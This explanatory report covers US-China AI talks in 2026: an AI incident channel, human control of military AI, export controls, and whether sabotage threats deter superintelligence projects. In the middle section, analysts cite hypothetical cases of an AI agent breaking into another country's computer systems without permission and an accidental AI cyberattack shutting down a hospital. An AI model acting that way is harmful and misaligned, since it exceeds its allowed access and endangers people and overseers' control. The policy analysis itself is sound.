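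Xi then visited Washington, and the two countries announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements in which both governments promise to "exchange views" on risks and benefits and to hold the next exchange in November, or by November in the American version. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title doesn't mean the two sides had agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability. China kept the term AI in its own statement but, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said it respected the American wording.

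Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. But the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which could matter more than the AI dialogue if a cyberattack looked like the start of a war.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology specialist Paul Triolo says that before the channel can operate, both governments would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. He thinks one likely case is an AI agent that gets into computer systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an accidental cyberattack by AI that shuts down a hospital.

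A channel of this kind could make mistaken retaliation less likely. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, China might think the United States was sabotaging its AI development. A prompt warning could prevent that if China believed it. But a state that was sabotaging its rival could also use the channel to call an attack an accident, so technical evidence would make a warning more convincing. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which is the same problem that inspections face, on a smaller scale.

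Bessent described broader aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

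Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The new understanding would cover many more military operations, but TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be verified.

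The following day, Trump announced the joint guardrails. He didn't say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ. His tone had changed since September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead. But in Shenzhen he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. He might not consider an agreement between two governments to be globalist regulation, but he seems unlikely to accept the international control of chips that MIRI wants.

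The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. United Daily News reported in advance that officials on both sides were still working out the agenda, participants and topics. Because the report was published before the meeting, it isn't evidence that the meeting took place or led to anything.

Competition over compute continued during the talks. The US Commerce Department introduced restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, where they can rent the chips instead of buying them. According to TechRadar, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, and that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from competing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left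 the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

Trump also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad. If he did, more American compute would be in the United States, out of reach of the drones that hit data centres in the Gulf. China would also have fewer American data centres to attack outside the United States, so any physical attack would carry a greater risk of war. Trump presented the policy as a way to keep construction in the United States and did not mention sabotage.

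### What their conduct reveals about deterrence

If the two countries were already deterring each other from building superintelligence, one would expect some sign that a government had held back a project for fear of attack. The published terms of the dialogue do not limit how capable a system either country may build. Finance and trade officials lead the dialogue, which suggests that the two governments currently treat AI mostly as part of their economic relationship. Talks about what would provoke sabotage would presumably need military and intelligence officials.

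Secret deterrence would leave fewer traces. Governments could exchange warnings through intelligence services, or hold back without explaining why. But a threat works only if the people who decide on AI development know about it, and in the United States those people include company executives and investors. It would be difficult to hide a serious threat from all of them and still change what they build.

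The talks are also consistent with waiting and with racing. A government that wanted to finish first would still want a way to explain an accident to its rival, and one that was stalling would welcome a dialogue that imposed no limits. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. According to VOA, he argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder. On his account, competition is enough to explain the modest results, without a threat of sabotage.

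Export controls are the clearest American attempt to slow China's AI development, and they show that the United States is willing to accept some losses to do so. But they are much less risky than sabotage, because they only withhold what the United States can legally refuse to supply, whereas sabotage would destroy something China already owns. A government might use export controls for many years without ever being willing to commit sabotage.

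Stronger evidence would be a stated limit on development, an inspection of a frontier data centre, or a government's decision to stop a project after a warning from its rival. Even a decision to stop could be hard to interpret, because pressure for restraint also comes from inside the United States. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and now leads AI at Meta, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. If the United States did slow down, its government might be responding to voters' fears, and China would have trouble telling whether its threats had made any difference.
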